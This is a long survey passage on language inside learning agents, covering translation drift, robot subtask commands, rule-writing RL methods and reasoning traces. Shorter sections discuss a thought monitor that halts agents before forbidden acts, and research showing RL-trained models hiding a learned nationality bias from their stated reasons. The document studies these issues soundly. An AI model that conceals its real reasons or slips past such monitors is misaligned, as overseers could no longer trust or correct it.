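Two groups tried to keep the instructor's language stable. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one and rewarded the first for the quality of the final German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

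Adding a reward for plausible English repaired most of the damage, but plausible sentences can still have the wrong meaning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an agent conveys "2 elephants and 1 lion" by writing that democracy is a political system. They therefore added a second reward for English that matched a picture of the scene, to tie the words to what they describe. With both rewards, the English scored 26.24 and the German 27.86. A translator that skipped English scored 30.73.

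*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs no pictures. It repeatedly copies the current agent, trains the copy briefly on the reward, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's output. Because the original gets only a limited number of imitation steps, it tends to pick up the regular patterns and miss the odd new habits. In the same translation game, the German score rose by 12.6 points with no loss of English. The method evidently holds back drift only while it runs, since the English deteriorated sharply when the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with reward alone, even though the German kept improving.

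A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), combines the imitation cycle with continued training on human text. On its own, training that mixed in human text could collapse late, and the imitation cycle alone made the agent worse at predicting what people write. Both translation studies measure how well the English matches human English, whereas the MiniRTS tests measure whether an executor acts on a command correctly. Training with reward can also make a language model's reasoning traces hard to read, but a command whose meaning has drifted is harder to spot because it still looks like a good sentence.

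### Robots that receive written subtasks

In several robot systems from 2025 and 2026, a model that handles images and text gives instructions to a controller. The controller is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes the general form as one policy that selects an instruction and another that selects actions given the instruction and the current observation. These two policies correspond to I and E.

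The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two systems from the company Physical Intelligence. Hi Robot breaks a request into steps and revises them when the user comments, while π0.5 uses the same model to write a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and to generate the movements. In *τ₀-VLA* (2026), the controller receives the generated subtask as its language command. *Actions as Language* (2025) expresses the subtask, the motion plan and even the movements themselves in words.

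A robot can succeed at a task without following its written subtasks. If a plate is the only object on the table, a controller that always grasps the nearest object will seem to follow "pick up the plate". *LangForce* (2026) trained a controller with the instructions removed. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of controller with instructions. The scenes were so similar to the training data that the picture alone nearly determined what to do. A high success rate on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a controller uses its instructions.

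A better test keeps the scene and changes the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) does this with LIBERO-CF, a set of familiar scenes paired with new but feasible requests, and finds that controllers often carry out the task they learned for that scene instead. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranges red and blue objects so that colour no longer predicts position as it did in training. The controller GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction that gave a position but only 5% of those that gave a colour, against 50% for guessing. It had learned to move downward in response to the word "red". In the signalling game's terms, θ_E for colour words was about 0.05, although this was caused by a coincidence in the demonstrations rather than by a reward.

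*RoboFollow* (2026) scores what the robot appears to be trying to do separately from how well it does it, so a clumsy grasp need not count as a failure to follow the instruction. Performance fell sharply after very small changes to the scene or the instruction, and existing training methods did not solve the problem. The scenes were deliberately simple, so it is less likely that difficult movements caused the drop.

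These experiments used instructions from a benchmark, and a robot's own planner may phrase its subtasks differently. There is less evidence about complete systems that combine a planner and a controller. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built a controller that accepts subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", and positions in the camera image. The model that issues the commands writes out its reasoning first, but the controller receives only the final command and the image.

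In one experiment, a person replaced the commanding model and could issue a new command about every two seconds. The robot then succeeded on nearly every task. As in the MiniRTS test, the new instructor used words in their ordinary sense, and the result suggests that the controller responds to them well enough for a skilled operator. The controller may still have failed to follow some commands, because the operator could see a mistake and try different wording. When Gemini gave the commands, the robot sometimes reached for a vegetable after being told to reach for a hammer, so someone reading only the commands would have been misled about that first attempt. Gemini then corrected the robot by telling it to "move right and up to the hammer handle".

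Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, address how well movements match subtasks. They point out that success rates do not show this and that the field has no established measure of it. They trained a model to score how well a subtask, an image and a movement fit together, then used the scores to teach a planner which subtasks to prefer. On a block-pushing dataset, the average movement error was 0.163 with this method, 0.164 with ordinary supervised training, and 0.158 when the controller received subtasks written by people.

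Wulff and colleagues conclude that the generated subtasks are useful to the controller. But the controller also received the overall task and the image, so the three errors may instead be similar because it made little use of the subtask. Shuffling the subtasks between scenes would help distinguish these explanations. Outsiders can't readily run such a test on every system. For example, *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) notes that the open-source release of π0.5 left out its subtask prediction.

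Designers can also check whether a robot's actions match its written plan while it is running. *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several possible action sequences and has a separate vision-language model choose the one whose outcome best matches the plan. The plan then helps determine what the robot does even if the controller tends to ignore it, as long as the vision-language model judges the outcomes correctly.

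## Agents whose decisions pass through written rules

A rule pairs a condition with an action, as in "on a red square, go south". It applies wherever the condition holds, even in places the agent has never visited, whereas a command such as "move right and up to the hammer handle" is of no further use once the robot has moved. Researchers have built rules into learning agents mainly by using them to bias what the agent learns or by giving them to a language model to read before each action.

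### Writing a rule from the best and worst episodes

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step training loop called PLLB. First, the agent plays some episodes with its current policy. A language model then compares the episodes with the highest total reward to those with the lowest, and writes a rule for getting high reward and avoiding low. Finally, the agent learns a new policy guided by that rule, and the loop repeats. The loop cannot begin until two episodes have clearly different rewards, because the language model writes the rule by contrasting episodes.

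The bad episodes help the language model discard habits common to good and bad play. In one task, a model describes photographs of birds. When the researchers showed the rule-writing model only high-reward descriptions, it recommended mentioning the bird's actions to make the text more vivid. The captions then included guesses about mating displays, which earned no reward.

### How a rule enters the arithmetic

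A Q-learning agent works with numbers, so the researchers first convert the rule into numbers. They give a language model the rule and the current observation, ask for the next action, and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities form a second policy, π_L. For the rule "on a blue square, go right", an ideal π_L would put all its probability on "right" at blue squares and spread it evenly across the actions at all other squares.

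PLLB borrows the next step from InstructRL, an earlier method by Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh in which a person writes the instruction. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate for a move by assuming that it will next take the action with the highest Q. PLLB changes that assumption:

a′ = the action a that maximises Q(s′, a) + λ log π_L(a | s′)

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state the move leads to, and λ sets the strength of the rule. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability approaches 0, so the formula works mostly by penalising actions that the rule makes unlikely.

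Suppose the agent stands on a red square and its rule is to go south on red. Its own estimates favour east, with Q(south) = 0.3 and Q(east) = 0.9. The language model gives south a probability of 0.85 and east 0.05. The other two directions score low on both measures.

| λ | Score for south | Score for east | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | East |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | East |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.60 | South |
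| 1 | 0.14 | −2.10 | South |

At λ = 0.5, the score for south is 0.3 + 0.5 × log 0.85 = 0.22, and the score for east is 0.9 + 0.5 × log 0.05 = −0.60. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.21.

The rule also changes what the agent learns about the move that brought it to the red square. If that move earned no reward and γ is 0.9, ordinary Q-learning would value it at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With λ at 0.5, PLLB values it at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, because its update assumes the agent will go south next. The logarithm determines which estimate the agent passes back but is not included in the stored estimate.

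At the end of each round, the new policy takes the action with the highest Q, without using the rule. In the example, that policy would still go east on the red square, whatever the value of λ, until further experience changed one of the two estimates. The rule therefore guides the agent only during training, and deleting it afterward would not change the agent's behavior. Text and action are less closely connected here than in MiniRTS, where the executor reads commands as it plays.

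The published values of λ were 0.25 in a signalling game and 0.2 for a robot. In a maze, λ switched between 0 and 1 from step to step, and the parameter controlling the switch never went above 0.4. The maze gives a reward of at most 1, while a rule as definite as the one in the example creates a gap of 2.8 between south and east when λ is 1. The agent would therefore follow the rule on those steps regardless of its own estimates, and ignore the rule when λ is 0.

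Srivastava and colleagues also had the language model write three rules per round in the signalling game and four in the maze, and combined them when computing π_L. Someone who reads just one of the rules therefore sees only part of the text that shaped the policy.

### A signalling game with 120 correct codes

The signalling game, SaySelect, resembles the triangle-and-square game that Jacob and colleagues used to study semantic drift, but is larger. A speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and can communicate only by sending numbers to a listener, who has to pick the blue balls. Any of the 120 one-to-one codes between numbers and balls can earn the full reward, but people expect "2" to mean ball 2.

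Agents trained by ordinary Q-learning solved the game with codes that a person would not guess. PLLB agents learned just as fast but settled on the code people expect. After 6,000 episodes, their average reward was 0.96, and the listener's policy had a similarity of 0.97 to the expected code, on a scale from 0 to 1. The early rules were poor, such as choosing ball 4 whenever the speaker sent 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the fifth round, the rule was to choose the ball with the number the speaker sent.

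The reward treats all 120 codes alike, so the agents probably converged on this one because the language model is biased towards matching numbers. A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers swapped the labels on the good and bad episodes, so that the language model wrote rules from false evidence. The resulting agents learned slowly, but their similarity to the expected code was still 0.65, higher than for agents without rules. Some of the order in the final policy evidently came from the language model's expectations rather than the agents' experience.

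PLLB can learn other codes when the reward favors them. In a second version, the researchers made the speaker always use a scrambled code. The language model's fifth rule gave a complete scrambled mapping, beginning with ball 1 for "1" and ball 4 for "2". The listener learned faster than one permanently instructed to match the speaker's number.

### Coloured mazes

In the maze task, the agent has to find the exit from a seven-by-seven grid in as few steps as possible. The researchers used red for about half of the squares where the best move is south, and blue for about half of those where the best moves are north and then east. They left the rest white.

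The agent's Q-learning table has an entry for each position and does not include colour. The language model that writes the rule is given sequences of colours and moves, but not positions. The rule can therefore contain only what can be inferred from the colours, and the table has to hold everything else, including where to go on most of the white squares.

Every final rule contained the instruction to go south on red, and 60% also contained the harder instruction for blue. Some rules mixed instructions about colours with a route through one particular maze. In one, for example, the agent was to keep going east on white until it saw red, then go south, then go east again until it saw blue, and so on.

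On the first maze, PLLB learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning. In a new maze with the same colour scheme, it learned faster than both the Q-learning agent, which couldn't see the colours, and a linear agent, which received the colour as an extra number but converged slowly. When the researchers changed the colours' meaning, so that red meant "go west", PLLB adapted and the linear agent did not recover. All the final rules included the new meaning of red, and half included the new meaning of blue.

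Srivastava and colleagues also let the language model play alone, using the final rules. It solved none of the mazes within the time limit. They conclude that the agent needs experience that nobody has put into words. The result is less surprising given that the model was Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and had no map of the walls. It received only its past moves and the current observation, in a task that describes squares by their colour.

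Still, fuller descriptions don't necessarily solve the problem. *When to ASK* (2026) tested language models on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Even with descriptions of the environment and prompts to reason step by step, the models alone scored near zero on the test maps. Adding their advice to an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually made no measurable difference on maps of the same size. PLLB's mazes were better suited to advice because the researchers had built in a regularity that can be stated in one sentence.

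### Describing pictures and lifting bags

When the agent is itself a language model, PLLB adds the rule to the prompt instead of using the formula. The researchers used this version in two tasks in which a speaker describes a hidden picture and a listener tries to reproduce it. In the first, Builder, the picture consists of coloured shapes on a grid. The speaker originally gave coordinates in several formats, and the rules required it to use only one.

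The other task, Birds, uses photographs, and the listener is an image generator. The reward measures how much closer the generated image is to the target than to three photographs that differ from the target in one property, such as colour. The table gives average rewards over five trials for three such properties.

| Property rewarded | No rule | Rule from good and bad examples | Rule from good examples only | Rule from swapped labels |
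|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.69 | 2.93 | 2.64 | 1.43 |
| Background | 1.27 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Species | 1.59 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.21 |

Rules based on swapped labels did worse than no rule, so the benefit depends on the rule's content and not merely on having more text in the prompt. The evidence for including bad examples is weaker, because the differences for colour and species are smaller than the results' margin of 0.3 to 0.5 either way.

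In these tasks the rule directly affects behaviour, so deleting it from the prompt would change the next description. But a rule such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately" covers only what to mention. The model still recognises a red chest and chooses the words for it inside the network.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag off a shelf. A controller trained in advance planned the movement, so the agent had to learn only where to grip. With no experience of the task, a vision-language model suggested gripping the handles, where a heavy bag can tear. After comparing good and bad grips, it wrote rules that favoured the middle of the bag over the handles. Over 20 runs, agents with these rules reached a higher reward than agents that learned from images alone or that always received the advice to grip the handles. They also adapted faster to a new bag in a new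 place.

One rule included the explanation that gripping the middle would "ensure a stable grip". The reward reflected whether the lift succeeded and how hard the bag pulled on the arm's shoulder joint, so the language model supplied this explanation itself. Such an explanation can be wrong even when the rule correctly describes what worked.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of language from that of having any short summary of good behaviour. A summary made of learned codes would be the natural comparison, but they argue that it would need training on many variations of each task, whereas a language model already has useful concepts. People can also read the rules, and participants given the maze rules solved new mazes in fewer steps.

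### One rule out of five

Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning (RBRL), which Mauricio Tec, Guojun Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, uses a rule in every decision. Its tasks involve allocating scarce resources. In one, the agent chooses the days on which to issue a limited number of heat alerts. In two others, it chooses which patients get a limited number of monitoring devices.

Suppose it is a hot day in July and a county has three heat alerts left for the summer. A language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and proposes five rules. One might be to issue an alert if the heat index is above 100°F and at least two alerts remain, and another might be to save alerts for August unless the heat has lasted three days. A trained network, the selector, picks one of the five. If it picks the first rule and the heat index is 104°F, the language model applies the rule and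 issues an alert, leaving the county with two. The environment then returns a reward based on the effect on people's health. The language model also writes an explanation of the decision.

Only the selector learns. Its training reward combines the result in the environment with the quality of the rule:

r = r_env + w · r_rule

where w is the weight given to the rule's quality. To obtain r_rule, a language model acts as judge and answers three yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

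- Is the rule enough to predict the action?
- Does the rule contain enough detail to show that it applies to the current state?
- Is the rule compatible with the action that the agent took?

The question about prediction tests simulatability, with a language model in place of a human reader. The rule "Issue an alert when conditions are dangerous" would probably fail because a reader could not tell whether 104°F counts as dangerous, while the rule about the heat index would pass.

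A person can see all five candidate rules and which one was chosen, but not why, because the selector is an ordinary neural network that uses attention to compare the rules with the state. Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) describe a similar selector in *Select-to-Act*. Their agent plays a game that comes with written tips, so it does not have to invent any. One encoder turns the state into a vector, another does the same for each tip, and a learned function scores how well each tip fits the state. The softmax function turns these scores into the probabilities of choosing each tip. A separate policy then acts on the chosen tip for a fixed number of steps before the selector chooses again. This agent outperformed two earlier ones that combined all the tips into a single input.

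Zhang and colleagues also reward the selector when the vector for the chosen tip resembles the average vector of the states that follow. This reward serves a similar purpose to RBRL's question about compatibility and has a similar weakness. Because training adjusts both encoders, the two vectors could become more alike without the agent's behaviour becoming closer to the tip's ordinary meaning.

### What the rule reward changes

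Tec and colleagues compared RBRL with PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network directly on reward. After 2,000 training steps, RBRL was ahead in all three environments. A language model starts with some information about when a heat alert is useful, while PPO must learn this by trial and error. When PPO was trained for 100,000 steps, RBRL still did better on heat alerts but worse on both patient-monitoring tasks. RBRL's early lead therefore comes partly from needing less training, which is useful where training steps are hard to obtain, but it does not show that rules lead to a better final policy.

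The researchers also removed the rule reward and trained the selector on task reward alone. Task reward held steady or rose slightly, but the explanation scores fell. Task reward evidently does little to favor rules that explain the action well, so good explanations have to be rewarded separately. Training to win at MiniRTS likewise did little to make the executor keep the ordinary meaning of "swordman".

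The reliability of that reward depends on the judge. The judge gave the compatibility question a score of 1 every time. Either the language model always followed the selected rule or the judge could not detect when it did not. In both cases, the selector cannot learn from a constant score. Pairing each rule with an action from a different day would help distinguish these possibilities, since a competent judge should then sometimes answer no.

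The other weakness is that RBRL writes its final explanation after choosing the action. The explanation that a user would read is therefore post-hoc and may include reasons that played no part in the choice. RBRL selects the rule before the action, which makes the rule part of an explanation by design, but the rule doesn't fully determine the action because the language model also uses its own knowledge. If the model would have issued the alert under any of the five rules, the selected rule didn't affect the decision that day.

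### Finding a good rule is harder than following one

PLLB and RBRL both depend on a language model's ability to write useful rules. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested this ability separately from the ability to follow rules. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models with fixed weights on eight kinds of short text game, including arithmetic, map reading and collecting coins. The table shows how much each type of rule changed the success rate. Each row comes from a separate study with its own baseline, an agent that kept its original instructions.

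| Source of the rules | Change in success rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Full step-by-step records of play | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Comparisons of two actions from the same state | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| Repeated search with GEPA, a tool for improving prompts | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

Human-written rules raised success from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could use good advice. None of the learned rules produced a reliable gain. The human rules also had the advantage of labels that matched them to the right kind of game.

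An audit of 32 learned rules helps explain the difference. Only seven linked a recognisable condition to a workable action that should hold across games of that kind. Nine were too vague to affect a decision, nine were wrong about the goal or about what caused what, five included a detail copied from a single game, and two were malformed. One rule required the agent to take a coin when the south door was open, even if no coin was in sight. A single person did the audit and knew where the rules came from, so the exact counts are uncertain.

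Choosing among rules was also unreliable. With eight practice games per category, the selection procedure accepted a coin rule that cut successes from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20. RBRL's selector learns from much more experience and chooses a rule for the current state instead of adopting one permanently, but it still cannot do better than the best of the five candidates.

Ray and Goyal's results come from small models that wrote their own rules, and stronger models may write better ones. But a legible rule can still be a bad lesson, so the audit also applies to PLLB's mazes, where the final rules combined a general lesson with details of one maze.

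A rule can also go out of date as the agent improves. Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, address this with JERP, which updates its rules and the language model's weights from the same episodes. JERP keeps a pool of scored rules for each task and places the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. After a group of attempts, a second language model with fixed weights compares them with earlier successes. This model can add a rule, edit one, merge several, or vote a rule up or down. Rules with low scores drop out of the pool.

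On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, JERP succeeded 61.5% of the time. GRPO, which updates the weights by comparing attempts at the same task, reached 57.8% without rules. On WebShop, a simulated shop, JERP reached 64.1% and GRPO 56.2%. The gains on ALFWorld came from tasks with more steps, such as heating an object before putting it away, and JERP did worse than GRPO on the two simplest types of task. When Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules after the initial stage, progress slowed.

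Ye and Yu intend training to build reliable behaviour into the model's weights, which makes the rules harder to use as explanations. Once the model has learned to open the microwave before using it, a rule to do so may stay in the prompt without affecting what the agent does, and a reader could not tell it apart from a rule the agent still needs.

### Rules that act without a language model

*LangMARL* (2026) goes further than JERP by treating the text itself as the policy. Before each action, a language model reads the text and a description of the state, and learning consists of rewriting the text. Everything the agent has learned is therefore readable, but the language model still interprets it, and two models could act differently on the same instructions.

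*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose policy is a collection of structured entries that define conditions, actions, goals and ways of recovering from mistakes. An ordinary program checks which entries apply and carries out the resulting action, so no language model takes part in a decision. For every action, the program lists the entries it used.

A language model does help write the entries between episodes. In one example, the agent holds an object in front of a closed cabinet and repeatedly fails to put it inside. The model proposes a rule to open the cabinet if four conditions hold: the task requires putting the object inside, the agent is holding the object, the agent is at the right place, and the cabinet is closed but can be opened. The system accepts the rule only if it does no harm on tasks the agent could already do and either helps with cabinets of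 this kind or makes play more efficient without reducing success. This test is stricter than the one Ray and Goyal's coin rule passed.

On ALFWorld, the agent began with no task rules and added 13 over three rounds. After the first round it solved all 41 tasks that involved moving objects, after the second all 18 that involved examining something under a lamp, and after the third all 75 that involved cleaning, heating or cooling, which completed the 134-game test set. If failures on these same games prompted the new rules, the final score of 100% shows that editing text could fix the agent's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar games.

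Cao and colleagues also gave the finished collection of rules to a language model and let it choose the actions. The model succeeded on 39.5% of ALFWorld games without the rules and on 50% with the rules in its prompt. When it could query the rules as a software tool, it reached 97.8%. The program that executes the rules directly scored 100%. These results are a warning for designs such as RBRL and LangMARL, because a language model can be given a sufficient rule and still fail to apply it properly.

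In Kintsugi, deleting a rule that the program needs changes the agent's behaviour at once, so its list of entries is a much stronger explanation than a rule that only appeared in a prompt. But the entries are less like ordinary English than PLLB's rules, and someone has to connect them to the environment, because the program needs a structured description of the objects present and a set of skills to call. In robot simulations, a rule can explain why the robot decided to grasp a tool but not how the gripper moves. Most of the remaining failures in one set of simulations occurred in the step between the rules and the physical movements, and a tool-hanging task was the hardest.

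A set of rules that controls an agent on its own must also cover every situation. Terra and colleagues meet this problem when they turn explanations of a trained network back into rules. They weight each rule by how often its condition occurred with the action, but some states match no rule, either because they never arose in the recorded episodes or because the method dropped a rare condition. For those states, a further procedure estimates which action to take, so no written condition corresponds to the agent's choice.

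## Agents that write out their reasoning before each action

A fixed set of rules can leave some states uncovered, but a language model can write new text for every state it meets. In many recent agents, the model writes a reasoning trace and then gives its action. With s for the state, c for the trace (often called a thought) and a for the action, the policy has two factors:

π(c, a | s) = π(c | s) · π(a | c, s)

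The first factor is the probability of writing a thought in this state, and the second is the probability of taking the action after that thought. Suppose the agent in the corridor is on square 2. With probability 0.8 it writes "The reward is below me", after which it moves down with probability 0.95. Otherwise it writes "I should look around", after which it moves down with probability 0.3. Its overall probability of moving down is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82.

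A latent language policy has the same form, with a command in place of the thought. In agents that write out their reasoning, a single network usually produces both the thought and the action, and the thought can contain observations, guesses and plans as well as commands. The second factor still includes s, so the action may not depend on the thought. If the agent moved down 95% of the time after either thought, the thought would have no influence on the action, however sensible it sounded.

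Designers can get a model to write out its reasoning before each action by putting examples in its prompt, training it to imitate recorded thoughts, or rewarding it for the results of its actions.

### Examples in a prompt

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, treated a thought as an extra kind of action. Unlike an ordinary action, a thought doesn't change the environment or return a new observation, but it is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The researchers left the weights of PaLM-540B, a large language model, unchanged and gave it one or two solved tasks in which a person had written thoughts alongside the actions. In ALFWorld's household tasks, these thoughts split the goal into parts, tracked progress, or suggested where to look for an object.

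For comparison, the researchers deleted the thoughts from the same examples. With the best of six prompts, the model solved 71% of ALFWorld games with thoughts and 45% without. Even the worst prompt with thoughts reached 48%. On WebShop, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of the situation. In one game it kept trying to use a pepper shaker that was not in the sink where it was looking. The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter, since the model solved only 53% of ALFWorld games when its thoughts were limited to the current state and the remaining goal.

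*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the examples resemble the new task, not to the mixing of reasoning with action or to the content of the reasoning. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance. Similarity alone can't explain the gap that Yao and colleagues found, because their model without thoughts had equally similar examples. But the model with thoughts may have benefited from copying the thoughts in its examples and changing the names of the objects, which would require much less reasoning than its written thoughts suggest.

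An agent can also reach a correct result after writing an incorrect thought. Yao and colleagues read 50 traces in which the model had answered a factual question correctly using Wikipedia, and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6% of them.

### Imitating recorded thoughts

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent on demonstrations that paired each action with a thought. Their agent has two networks. The Thought Generator reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought. The Action Generator reads the mission, the observations and the new thought, and picks an action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce one combined loss:

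loss = Σₜ [ −α log π_T(cₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, c₁…cₜ₋₁) − log π_A(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, cₜ) ]

Here m is the mission, o is an observation, and t is the step number. The first term is large when the Thought Generator, π_T, gives the recorded thought a low probability, and the second is large when the Action Generator, π_A, gives the recorded action a low probability. The researchers set α to 2, which doubles the weight of the thought term. If the networks gave the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action 0.8, that step would add 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.61 to the loss.

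The Thought Generator learns only from the recorded thoughts, which protects its language from the semantic drift seen in MiniRTS. Errors in the action do not train it because training uses calculus to pass corrections backwards through a network, and choosing a specific word interrupts that calculation.

The agent played the hardest level of BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. It could see only the seven-by-seven area in front of it, and it received its missions as sentences such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". The table compares Thought Cloning with behavioural cloning, which imitates only the actions.

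| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning with a larger network and twice the demonstrations | 92.7% |
| Both Thought Cloning networks, trained without recorded thoughts | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 96.2% |

Thought Cloning failed less than half as often as ordinary behavioural cloning, and more parameters and more demonstrations closed little of the gap. In the version without recorded thoughts, the first network passed unreadable numbers to the second. This version's results varied widely between runs, so its low score may be due more to the difficulty of training it than to the lack of words.

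The thoughts in this experiment were synthetic. BabyAI comes with a hand-written program that solves its missions, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's internal state into phrases such as "open red door to explore". They collected a million demonstrations this way and added some random thoughts and actions as noise. The phrases therefore gave the agent the solver's current plan, which it could otherwise only infer from the solver's actions. As with the human instructions in MiniRTS, part of the gain may come from this extra information.

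Synthetic thoughts also have an advantage over human ones. Each recorded thought is a true reason for the recorded action, because the solver acts on the same internal state that the phrases describe. Hu and Clune hope to train later agents on videos of people who talk while they play. These people also say things unrelated to the game, such as asking viewers to subscribe, and they may rationalize their actions, as the *Frogger* players may have done. Hu and Clune acknowledge that an agent could learn false but persuasive rationalizations from them.

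### Stopping the agent before a forbidden act

In another test, Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent then succeeded almost every time, even on missions much harder than those in its training. The Action Generator evidently followed good thoughts, and most of the agent's failures began with bad ones. This test is better evidence than the overall success rate that the text affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the text without changing the trained Action Generator.

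Hu and Clune also found that the agent almost always announced an action, such as picking up an object, before taking it, even on unfamiliar missions. This allowed a simple safety measure they call Precrime Intervention, in which a monitor checks each thought and halts the agent if it announces a forbidden act. They tested prohibitions against touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up whatever object the mission required. The last was the hardest test because the agent had been trained towards the forbidden act. In all three cases, halting the agent removed almost all violations without retraining.

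The conditions favoured the monitor because the thoughts used a small set of phrases, which makes a forbidden plan easy to recognise, and the agent had learned from demonstrations in which the thought named the next action. The experiment also counted only violations, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would stop a harmless action.

Readable thoughts also helped the researchers fix the agent. An early version wrote "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and followed this mistaken plan until it ran out of time at step 2,880. During training, its Action Generator had always received the solver's correct thoughts, so the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong one. When the researchers switched abruptly to the agent's own thoughts, it wrote nonsense such as "pickup door door", but switching gradually solved both problems.

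### How reward reaches a thought

Recorded thoughts are scarce, so many developers train on outcomes instead. The agent writes whatever thought it likes, takes an action and receives a reward. For a single step, the expected reward after a given thought is:

Q(s, c) = Σₐ π(a | c, s) · R(s, a)

As with the commands in MiniRTS, the reward R does not depend on the text, so a thought can earn credit only by making a rewarded action more likely. (Over several steps, a thought can also help later, because it stays in the text that the model reads.)

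Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct one of two doors. It chooses correctly 90% of the time after a thought that works out the answer, and 60% of the time after an empty thought such as "Let me pick a door". The useful thought raises the expected reward by 0.3, so training makes it more common. But training also adjusts π(a | c, s), and the agent may learn to recognise the correct door directly from the picture. If it reaches 99% after either thought, both thoughts have the same value and the reward no longer favours the useful one.

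The same calculation gives a false thought full credit when the right action follows it. A phrase that happened to come before several successes also becomes more common, even if it didn't help cause them. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model mentions what it relied on. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on loan applications with a simple hidden bias, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely gave it as a reason.

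### Agents trained with and without thoughts

Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing out thoughts helps a model learn from reward in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*. Their 7-billion-parameter model received an image and a task description, then wrote a thought followed by an action. PPO adjusted the whole model according to the task reward.

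PPO needs the probability of the agent's choice. The natural calculation adds the logarithms of the two factors in the policy, but a thought is much longer than an action, so its exact wording dominates the sum. In a card game, the average logarithm was −37.6 for the thought and about 0 for the action. The researchers therefore gave the thought a smaller weight, λ:

log π(a | s) ← λ log π(c | s) + log π(a | c, s)

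In a simple number task, learning failed when λ was 0.7 or more, because the wording dominated, and when it was 0.1 or less, because the thought had too little effect on training. The main experiments all used values between 0.2 and 0.5.

The log-probability of about 0 means that the action was almost certain by the time the model finished its thought. The prompt's template probably contributed, because it encouraged thoughts that ended with the chosen action. Once a thought names the action, the next step is easy to predict, whether or not the earlier sentences led to the choice.

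The table shows success rates for the full method, the same method without thoughts, and a conventional image network that is trained by reinforcement learning and writes no text. Each figure is the highest rate reached during training.

| Task | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a number towards a target | 89.4% | 26.9% | 87.1% |
| Make 12 from two cards | 50.0% | 29.9% | 0% |
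| Make 24 from four cards | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackjack | 40.2% | 40.4% | 38.8% |
| Average of the four | 45.5% | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| ALFWorld, from images | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0% |

About three quarters of the average gain on the first four tasks comes from the number task. The conventional network did almost as well on that task with no text, so the task doesn't require written reasoning, although this model needed it to learn. The task of making 12 from two cards is better evidence that the thoughts help, since it involves arithmetic and the conventional network never succeeded. In blackjack, where the agent only chooses whether to take another card, thoughts made no difference.

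### Thoughts that shrink

An agent's written thoughts can help early in training and still fade later. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tasks that included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and a "bandit" task, a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. The bandit options were named after professions. The model trained on "Teacher" and "Engineer", where "Engineer" was the riskier option with the higher payoff, and then had to choose between "Librarian" and "Trader". In a reversed version, the payoffs contradicted the professions' usual associations.

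The average length of the thoughts, in tokens, fell in every case:

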